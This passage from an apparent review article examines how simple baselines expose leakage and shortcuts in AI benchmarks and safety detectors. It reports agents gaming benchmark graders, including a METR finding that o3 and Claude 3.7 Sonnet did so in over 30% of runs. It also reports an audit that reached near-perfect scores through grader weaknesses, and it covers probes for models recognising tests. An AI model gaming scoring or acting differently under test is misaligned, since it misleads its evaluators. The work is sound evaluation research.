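The 200 phrases alone were enough to beat the specialists, yet removing them barely lowered the model's score. Watson and colleagues conclude that the summaries also contain genuine legal signal. They may be right, but the other 4,800 phrases could also reflect the judge's decision in less obvious ways, just as house style kept the score high when Verma deleted the top words from the fake-news articles. Although a collapse after deletion shows that the model depended on the deleted features, a steady score doesn't rule out leakage or shortcuts in the remaining ones.

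Perlich and colleagues tested whether the KDD Cup leak would survive deleting the patient number. Using only the spots that were not cancer, they tried to predict each patient's number range from the other 117 measurements. A logistic regression predicted the range below 20,000 with an AUC of 0.865 and the range above 4,870,000 with an AUC of 0.75. Any reasonable model could therefore partly infer where a patient's data came from, and with it the cancer rate, even without the patient number. They concluded that all the contestants had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it. Trying to predict a deleted column from the remaining ones adds little work to any deletion test.

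Even a successful deletion may remove only part of the inflation. Korkmaz compared a careful procedure with a leaky one for predicting three-year survival from gene activity in 2,015 samples from 14 ovarian cancer studies. Both used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so the 0.200 difference in AUC is between two procedures and not between a black box and a baseline. Korkmaz changed one thing at a time:

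| Step | AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test on studies left out of training, using 100 selected genes | 0.610 | |
| Use all 2,000 genes | 0.682 | +0.072 |
| Split the samples at random, ignoring which study they came from | 0.717 | +0.035 |
| Add three leaking features | 0.810 | +0.093 |

The leaking features account for 47% of the difference. Deleting all three would still leave the score inflated by the random split. The gain from using more genes is not leakage. The 47% also depends on the order of the steps, because a leaking feature may add more or less to a model that already performs well.

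A one-feature scan would not easily have found any of the three features. The strongest, which was the outcome with a lot of random noise added, scored 0.54, far below the threshold of 0.9. The multivariate scan did separate the two procedures, with a *p*-value of 0.01 for the leaky data and 0.27 for the careful data.

### Reading a simple copy of a black box

When researchers can't fit their own model to the original data but can send cases to a black box and record its predictions, they can fit a readable model to those predictions. However, the readable model's coefficients may not accurately describe how the black box works.

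Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, discuss COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found a statistically significant coefficient for race, and concluded that the score depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and Carlson object that COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, and that the evidence for an effect of race disappears once the analysis allows for this. If age differs between racial groups, the race coefficient can include part of the effect of age that a linear term misses.

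Language models can now write much more detailed copies. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a reversed risk factor or a sudden step in risk at some age. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions and wasn't told that any flaws had been planted. Its copies explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs on average, but they were long, with a median of 128 terms.

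GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote with the three types of flaw in mind found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 checkable reports of problems, 60% failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, mostly because they described real but small steps, and 15% described something that wasn't in the model.

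The planted flaws were errors in the models' outputs, not leaks, so the study doesn't show how well this method would find a leaking feature. It does show that an accurate description of a model can be unreliable evidence about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without planted flaws. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

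## What do simple baselines show about tests of AI capabilities?

A readable model is a poor comparison for a large language model. A language model trained on much of the internet is expected to beat a word count or a short decision tree at law questions or programming, so a large gap between their scores is no reason for suspicion. The baseline alarm is more useful here because it relies on a solver that should fail. This can be a model that answers a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions and should score at chance, or, for a test of practical tasks, a trivial agent that does nothing useful and should score zero.

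### Multiple-choice tests without the questions

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues applied the partial-input method to popular language-model tests. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. If a test came with training data, they used that. Otherwise they trained on half of the test and scored the model on the other half.

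On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with ten options each, the model got 34% right, compared with 10% for guessing. To turn this into a share of items, suppose that the model can answer a share *s* of the items from the options and guesses on the rest. If *c* is the chance rate, its accuracy is

*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*, so *s* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For SuperGPQA this gives (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 27%. The last column below applies the same formula to the other tests.

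| Test | Guessing | Options only | Estimated share open to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 25% | 87% | 83% |
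| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

On MMMU Pro, the model saw neither the image nor the question.

The formula is crude because it treats every item as either fully solvable or a pure guess. A model that ruled out five of the ten options on every item and guessed among the rest would score 20%. The formula would put the share at 11%, even though every item partly reveals its answer. A better solver might also find hints that Qwen3-4B missed.

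Only the restriction on the solver's input is transparent here. The solver is a black box, so its score doesn't show which features of the options it used. The word counts that exposed flaws in the sentence-pair datasets were more informative because they identified specific words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody".

Machine-written text is one likely source of hints. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This made guessing less successful, but the estimated share of questions open to shortcuts rose from 19% to 34%. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, and the options alone were enough to reach 61% accuracy. Proebsting and Poliak found similar hints in machine-written sentence pairs.

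### When answering without the question is legitimate

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replied in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (October 2025) that a model can answer correctly without seeing the question by using the knowledge the test is meant to measure. For example, if three of the options are non-renewable resources, a well-informed student can work out what the question probably was.

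Twelve language models answered 1,000 items from each of three tests, with and without seeing the questions, and with and without written reasoning in each case. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. If reasoning mainly helped models exploit the options, it should have raised these scores a lot. It reliably raised them in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 of 36 when the models also saw the questions.

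To find out how the models succeeded, one of the team sorted 180 samples of their reasoning on ARC items by strategy. Sometimes the models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other cases they recalled facts, ruled out false statements (such as that rabbits eat mice), looked for what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the items it got right and 9% of those it got wrong. Shallow cues were more common when the models answered incorrectly.

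Balepur and colleagues also show how to test a suspected cue by editing the item. One question was about what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model that couldn't see the question correctly chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle, so its original success came from the odd-one-out cue.

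The written reasoning is weaker evidence than this kind of edit, since it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The team checked that the reasoning usually predicted the answer and mentioned cues they had planted. A model might also recognise an item from its training data and recall the question rather than infer it. None of the guesses matched a question word for word, but that doesn't rule out memory.

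The two teams also studied different kinds of models. Balepur and colleagues mostly used models with no special training on the tests. Chandak and colleagues' Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before such training and 41% after it. More than half of its lead over guessing appeared only after training, probably because it had learned patterns in the wording of that test's options. Reading another model's reasoning can't show that those patterns are harmless.

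Whether inferring the question from the answer options counts as a shortcut also depends on the claim. Inferring it takes real knowledge, so it barely weakens a claim that the model knows some biology. But people who ask a chatbot a question rarely supply four possible answers, one of which is correct. If the claim is that the model can answer such people's questions, the options are leakage even if the model uses them intelligently.

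Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest removing the options, having the model write its own answer, and using a second language model to compare that answer with the correct one. On mathematics problems, where software can check answers exactly, they measured how well each method agreed with the software's marks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models got credit for questions they could not answer without the options. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small model doing the comparison. Answer matching only works for questions with one specific answer, so many existing questions would need rewriting or removal.

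### BenchMarker's narrower count

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically distinguishes shortcuts from legitimate inference. Three strong language models are given only the answer options for each item, and they pick an answer and guess the question. The item counts as having a shortcut only if most of them pick the right answer and another language model judges that the guessed question differs from the real one.

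The choice of definition greatly changes how many TruthfulQA items are flagged. Counting every item answered correctly without the question would flag 83% of them, while BenchMarker flags 6%. BenchMarker flags 12% of both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, compared with the 19% and 34% in the table above.

These figures are probably too low. The same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so some of the matching guesses may come from memory, and BenchMarker would count those items as legitimate. BenchMarker's three models also weren't trained on the individual tests, so they would miss the wording patterns that Qwen3-4B seems to have learned. The judge also makes errors: it agreed with human reviewers on 82% of a validation sample, compared with 64% for labeling every item sound. The true share of items with harmful shortcuts plausibly lies between BenchMarker's count and the formula's estimate, but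 neither study establishes where in that range.

Shortcuts may matter less for comparing models than for judging how good they are. In one study, removing the items with shortcuts from 12 tests did not change the ranking of ten models, while removing badly written items moved some models by two places.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. A program called a scaffold passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results. Agent tests usually have no answer options to guess from, so the natural equivalent of a guessing baseline is an agent that does nothing.

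τ-bench simulates customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while working with its database. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse these, and the test passes it if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that returns only empty responses also leaves the database unchanged. It passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

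An agent built on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks, fewer than the agent that did nothing. The comparison is fragile because the three-point gap amounts to only one or two of the 50 tasks. The project's page, *τ-bench*, lists three GPT-4o agents with scores of 42%, 36.5% and 32.5%, so whether GPT-4o beats the do-nothing agent depends on the set-up and the run.

Some agents did far worse than an agent that does nothing, which passes 19 of the 50 tasks (38%). Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, lists scores of 16% for an agent using GPT-4.1 and 10% for one using DeepSeek R1, both models from 2025. If the leaderboard used the same tasks and marking, the DeepSeek agent passed only five tasks and must have failed at least 14 that it would have passed by doing nothing. The impossible requests are therefore a useful test of whether an agent leaves things alone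 when it should. But an agent that never reads the request gets the same credit as one that checks the rules and refuses. Reporting scores for the possible and impossible tasks separately would make them much easier to interpret.

The τ-bench result came from a wider review, in which Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. The checklist requires that a task be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested (task validity) and that the marking pass an agent only if it completed the task (outcome validity). Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On KernelBench, which tests programming for graphics processors, weak checks inflated the share of programs marked correct by about 31 percentage points. The team chose benchmarks that leading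 AI companies use or that had won academic awards, so seven in ten is not an estimate for all agent benchmarks. The overall rate may be higher, since popular benchmarks get more scrutiny.

Some developers now run a trivial agent while they are building a test. *CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in psychology experiments, includes a program that presses a random valid key on every trial. In an early version, this program met several of the criteria for human-like behaviour too easily, so the developers tightened two, dropped one and replaced another. In the later version, the program met each criterion in fewer than half of its sessions. Its average overall score was still 31.3, partly because it gets credit for finishing every experiment. That score is therefore a better baseline than zero for judging other agents on this test.

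### A script that nearly matched the best models

Very few agent benchmarks have a baseline that a person can read in full. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report one for ComtradeBench, their own earlier benchmark. Agents must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove the duplicates and submit a clean list. Agents using two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5. The baseline, a rule-based script with no language model, scored 96.8.

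As with the fake-news articles, such close scores are a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues traced the closeness to two faults. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The marking checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the correct ones, so an invented list got the same score as the right one.

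They then tested the repairs separately and together on seven models. Better marking alone left all the models tied, because the scaffold was still doing the task for them. Giving the models control but keeping the old marking hid the differences between them. With both repairs, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The new version also requires models to write out a long list of records, and difficulty with that clerical task may partly explain the zeros.

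The scaffold also affects scores on τ-bench, where switching among the four standard scaffolds changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of the models. Scores on such benchmarks therefore describe the model and its scaffold together.

### The audits of 2026

A do-nothing agent reveals only the points that a test awards for no work. Other audits looked for points that an agent could get by interfering with the test or finding its answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had an AI system search ten well-known agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. It found 219 flaws, and on nine of the benchmarks it achieved a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws were usually in a benchmark's basic design rather than in individual tasks. The main one was poor separation between the agent's workspace and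 the program that grades its work.

Like partial-input baselines, these results show that a shortcut is available but not how often ordinary agents take it. Models do sometimes game the scoring, though. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which the models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of runs.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined what agents had actually done in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They asked whether a shortcut was within reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the use earned points. An agent that reads a hidden file but makes no use of it, for instance, has not inflated its score. They found evidence of shortcuts and their use in 67.0% of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks on another, AutoLab. To measure the effect,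 they subtracted the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

*G* = *S*(with the shortcut) − *S*(without it)

Where the team could make this comparison, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These effects are large, but they come from runs with an identified shortcut, so they do not show that agent scores in general are inflated by half. The initial judgements also came from a language model, although the team checked them against the records.

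Tests also fail some agents that succeeded. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures on five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software, and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the scoring program marked it as failed. In the other seven the task was impossible, for example because a website had started blocking automated visitors. The error rate ranged from none of 24 failures on WorkArena to five of 23 on each of WebArena and AssistantBench.

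If this rate applied to an agent that scored 40%, about 9 percentage points of its 60% failure rate would be undeserved. The study covered only failures, so it doesn't show whether undeserved failures outnumber undeserved passes. A trivial agent can't reveal undeserved failures. To find them, benchmark makers need a baseline that should always pass, such as a program that carries out a known correct solution to each task. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends one.

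### Retrying as a baseline for complex agents

Simple baselines can also show whether an elaborate agent owes its score to its design. Several teams had built agents that criticise their own code, debug it step by step or search through alternative solutions. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three of these agents with simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. "Retry" runs the model up to five times, stopping once its code passes the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same but gradually increases the randomness of the model's output. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

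| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation, four models | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 (criticises its own code) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 (debugs step by step) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 (searches alternatives) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The best complex agent was no more accurate than warming, a simple retry rule, and cost more than twice as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and did slightly worse than a single attempt by GPT-4. As with the solvers for fluid equations, the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline rather than leakage, since the teams had not compared their agents with simple retrying. The retry rule is completely transparent, but the model it calls is not, so the comparison tests only what the agents' added complexity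 contributes.

HumanEval was already easy for GPT-4, which left little room for improvement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and self-criticism may help on harder programming tasks.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a similar pattern in more recent systems. Code evolution uses a language model to improve a population of programs over many rounds, and teams have used it to find better solutions to mathematical problems. Gideoni and colleagues compared a code evolution system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine problems, at $20 per problem. The simpler method generates many independent programs with the model and keeps the best. It equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs before generating more, equalled or beat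 ShinkaEvolve on six. They could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck.

They also found two reasons why a complex system can look better than it is. The first is that ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for one problem contained expert hints. It reached its best-known result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. If only one method in a comparison gets the hints, any improvement they produce will look like an advantage of the method itself. The second reason is the selection effect that Roth measured. When the systems searched for a good scaffold for competition mathematics, they tested each candidate only a few times and tended to choose ones that had scored well by luck. On new problems, all the chosen scaffolds did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

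### What benchmark makers have repaired

τ-bench has gone through several rounds of repair. *SABER* (2025) corrected contradictory rules and unclear requests in its airline and retail tasks and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline test lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and Princeton HAL now offers a cleaned version with the other 26. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has added corrections from outside users to its own version. Barres, one of the developers, dates their release to March 2026.

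These repairs mostly concern wrong or ambiguous tasks, which is a different problem from rewarding an agent that does nothing. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the second version of τ-bench still grades tasks by the final state of the database or by task-specific checks. An agent that does nothing would still pass any task where the right outcome is an unchanged database and no other check applies. Running the trivial agent on each new version would be an easy way to test this.

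Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to help repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. One faulty check had inflated agents' scores by 32.5 percentage points, and fixing another fault lowered their success rates by 10 points.

Repairs to multiple-choice tests have a worse record. TruthfulQA's original items had four options, and solvers could often find the right one by looking for the odd one out. A revised version has only one right and one wrong answer per item, but Qwen3-4B still got 83% without seeing the questions. GoldenSwag selected items that models found harder to answer from the options alone, but a solver trained on the options did better there than on the original HellaSwag. BenchMarker also found new faults in MMLU-Pro. The share of items with an implausible wrong option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a correct option marked wrong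 rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the correct answer is "zero" and an option marked wrong is "does not change", which means the same thing.

Wang and colleagues tested their patches by attacking the benchmarks again. The first patches stopped nearly all the original attacks, but a search for new ones showed that the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds of attacking and patching brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld by the third round. The other benchmarks need a redesign because the agent shares a workspace with the program that grades it, and patches to the code can't fix this.

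## What do simple baselines show about safety tests and detectors?

Safety researchers build detectors for things that are hard to judge from a language model's answers alone, such as whether the model is lying or whether a text was in its training data. Many of these detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Most probes are weighted sums, but they add up thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret.

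The argument for using a probe is that activations contain information missing from the text. A classifier given only the text is therefore a natural partial-input baseline. If it scores as well as the probe, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the wording.

### Detecting training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Auditors can use it to look for copyrighted books, check whether benchmark questions leaked into training, or test whether a model has really "unlearned" something. The simplest method, or attack, flags a text if the model predicts its words unusually well.

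To test an attack fairly, researchers need two sets of texts that differ only in whether the model was trained on them. They can get these by training a model on a random part of a collection and holding back the rest. Outsiders rarely have such a split for large commercial models, so they usually build the two sets afterwards. They take texts that were probably in the training data and look for similar ones that can't have been, often because they are too new.

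Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" baselines, which don't use the model at all, on eight of these datasets. One dataset, WikiMIA, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. The pages in the models' training data date from before 2017, and the others from 2023 or later. The first baseline is a fixed rule that labels a text as training data if the latest date in it is before 2023. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of the training texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. The second baseline, a classifier based on word counts that was trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest, identified 94.7%.

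| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Best blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Seen texts found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (extracts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, old and new articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Research papers, before and after July 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Research papers, all earlier ones and one later month | Seen texts found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
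| Research papers, two successive months | Seen texts found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captions of images) | Seen texts found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (whole books) | Seen texts found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Three of the eight wins are tiny. Most of the blind baselines also learn from labelled examples in the same dataset, which gives them an advantage over attacks that only apply a cut-off to the model's predictions. On BookMIA, the word-count baseline had partly learned to recognise authors. When no author appeared in both its training and test texts, its AUC fell to 0.803, below that of the best attack. The date rule needs no training, though, and still won on WikiMIA. Even a baseline that loses to the attacks points to a problem with the dataset if it beats chance, since a method that never consults the model should not. A good score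 on these datasets is therefore no evidence that an attack learns anything from the model, although the results don't prove that the attacks learn nothing.

Repairing such a dataset is difficult. One team compared only the last month of papers before a model's cut-off with the first month after it. That removed most of the difference in age, and the attack then found just 2.5% of the seen papers, where guessing would find 1%. Checking for a short list of rare words such as "speaker-dependent" still did slightly better. For LAION-MI, researchers translated foreign captions into English and selected captions so that seen and unseen ones were hard to tell apart on average, but a few unusual captions still revealed which group they belonged to.

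Das and colleagues recommend testing attacks on models with a known split between training and test data, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They also cite two other teams who found that some attacks fail when the seen and unseen texts are the same age. In an audit, an attack that mostly detects a text's age would label old benchmark questions contaminated and new ones clean, whatever the model had seen. It could also give the same result before and after a model unlearned something.

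### Detecting harmful requests

Several teams have proposed probes that detect harmful requests before a model answers them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the usual test, training each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, then testing it on other requests from the same two collections. Accuracy was above 98% in every combination. Naive Bayes, using only counts of words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, and mostly above 95%. As in the fake-news corpus, each class came from its own source, so a classifier can solve the test using anything that distinguishes the sources.

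Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes used this shortcut by having GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless requests to remove the original phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. They were evidently responding to how people phrase requests in these collections. They also responded to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

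On new collections, the probes made the opposite error and labelled most requests harmless. They caught at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and one probe caught none. On a new harmless collection, they were right about 79% to 95% of the requests. These figures may overstate how poorly the probes work because they depend on a fixed cut-off, as DistilBERT's F1 did in the fake-news study. An AUC would show how well the probes still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Training on more varied requests might improve the probes, since each had seen only one harmful collection and one harmless one.

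Comparison with a text baseline can also support a probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained word-count classifiers to recognise toxic language and sentiment. The toxicity classifier reached an AUC of 0.904, so much of that task can be done from vocabulary. The sentiment classifier reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe transferred from another model without new labels. Sentiment often depends on negation or sarcasm, which word counts handle badly, so the probe's advantage probably reflects real information about sentiment.

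### Detecting whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, its results won't predict how it behaves in real use. Several teams have therefore trained probes to find out whether models internally represent the difference between testing and real use. Their training data usually contrast benchmark questions with messages from real users. The two differ in format as well as purpose, since benchmark questions often come with lettered options.

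*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate purpose from format. It trained two probes, both logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The standard probe learned from only the benchmark questions and the users' messages, and the paired probe from all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

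| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format. It had not learned length, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups it was trained on. It had not learned formality either, because rewriting users' messages in an academic tone had almost no effect.

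The paired probe looks much better, and Devbunova concludes that it learned the purpose. But its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, and all the casual tests came from a single dialogue dataset. The probe could therefore have learned the typical topics and style of each source. A word-count classifier trained on the same four groups would show how well that strategy works. Neither probe classified any prompts from HarmBench or AdvBench as tests, although both are well-known safety tests, which suggests that neither probe learned a general idea of testing.

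### Dependence on the wording of the prompt

Some evaluation-awareness probes skip the training on labelled test questions. Researchers write one set of prompts that announce a test and another that announce ordinary use, and subtract the average activations:

*d* = average activation (test prompts) − average activation (use prompts)

They then measure how well the direction *d* separates other prompts. The model's score is the largest |AUC − 0.5| across its layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. Researchers have compared these scores across models to see whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

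Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, paired six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use and kept the task identical in all 36 pairs. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and the choice of wording could have produced either result. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

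A correlation based on four points is very unstable, but the pattern isn't just noise. The trend for a given wording was similar when Noël calculated it on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also produced both positive and negative correlations. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would need about nine pairs of wordings, whereas current studies use one.

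Even a meaningless direction also scores above zero, because the score ignores the sign and takes the best of 24 to 36 layers. Noël created such directions by randomly swapping which prompts counted as tests, and they reached between 70% and 116% of the scores in one of the published studies. The other study's finding, that scores rise with model size across 15 models, was less affected. Subtracting the part of the score that comes from choosing the best layer reduced the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

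Noël ran a word-count classifier on the 400 questions that both studies used for scoring. Its AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.595 for question length. The test items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests, so the word "choice" suggests a test and "write" suggests ordinary use. Noël warns that this doesn't show that word counts beat the probes, because the classifier learned from the labels of these questions and the probes did not.

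This result weakens a finding in favour of probes. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions in ways that made the models' answers much less reliable when they were asked directly whether they were being tested. A probe on the models' activations still had an AUC of at least 0.98, which the team took as evidence of a representation that doesn't depend on format. But a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the topic and probably many of the telltale words, so a classifier that only counts words might still work too.

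Nayan and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment that no text baseline could reproduce. They pushed a model's activations along the test direction as it answered, and the share of harmful requests it complied with changed by 7.5 percentage points. Random directions had no such effect. The test direction therefore influences behaviour, although it could still represent "looks like a benchmark" rather than "this is a test".

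Format is a shortcut if the claim is that a model has an abstract concept of being tested. But if the concern is that a model could behave differently in tests, recognising them by their format is enough. In that case, a word count that separates a test from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.993 is evidence of a flaw in the test itself, because any model that can read could also tell them apart.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models whether transcripts came from tests. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. One possible shortcut is that the model that wrote a transcript affects how real it looks. In a separate experiment, all six models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. If one model writes most of the test transcripts and another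 writes most of the ordinary ones, a judge can score well by recognising the writer. Nayan and colleagues found that format also matters. Their best model had an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts and 0.622 on Devbunova's four groups.

### Detecting made-up answers

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several hallucination detectors with a simple baseline, the length of the answer. It used three sets of factual questions and two small models, Llama and Mistral, and GPT-4o mini judged which answers were correct. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three sets.

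| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model finds its own answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalised entropy (uncertainty per word) | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore (how consistent the activations are across repeated answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank (how varied the activations are) | 0.678 | 0.697 |
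| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in length of repeated answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The table supports only a narrower version of the paper's conclusion that simple measures of length often match or beat more sophisticated detectors. On Llama, the length of a single answer did worse than every other detector, trailing perplexity by 0.113. On Mistral, it beat perplexity and length-normalised entropy but was 0.039 behind semantic entropy. Average length did better but, like semantic entropy, it requires the model to answer each question several times. The spread in length did well on Llama but was the worst detector on Mistral. Picking the best length measure for each model after seeing the results would give the baseline extra attempts.

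The paper makes a stronger case against the labels in earlier evaluations. Many of these counted an answer as wrong if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by ROUGE, was too low. Long answers contain many words that aren't in the reference, so answers of more than about 100 words or word fragments nearly always counted as wrong, even when they were right. Length had leaked into the labels, which favoured any detector that tracks length. On one set of questions, the AUC of perplexity for Mistral was 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely measure length, which can be counted directly with less computation.

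Length can be a legitimate clue that an answer is wrong. On short factual questions, these models did tend to give longer answers when they were wrong. The clue would be misleading if users asked for detailed explanations, because the right answers would be long too.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into its main measure. It credits a probe only with

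gain = probe's best accuracy − accuracy of the strongest baseline

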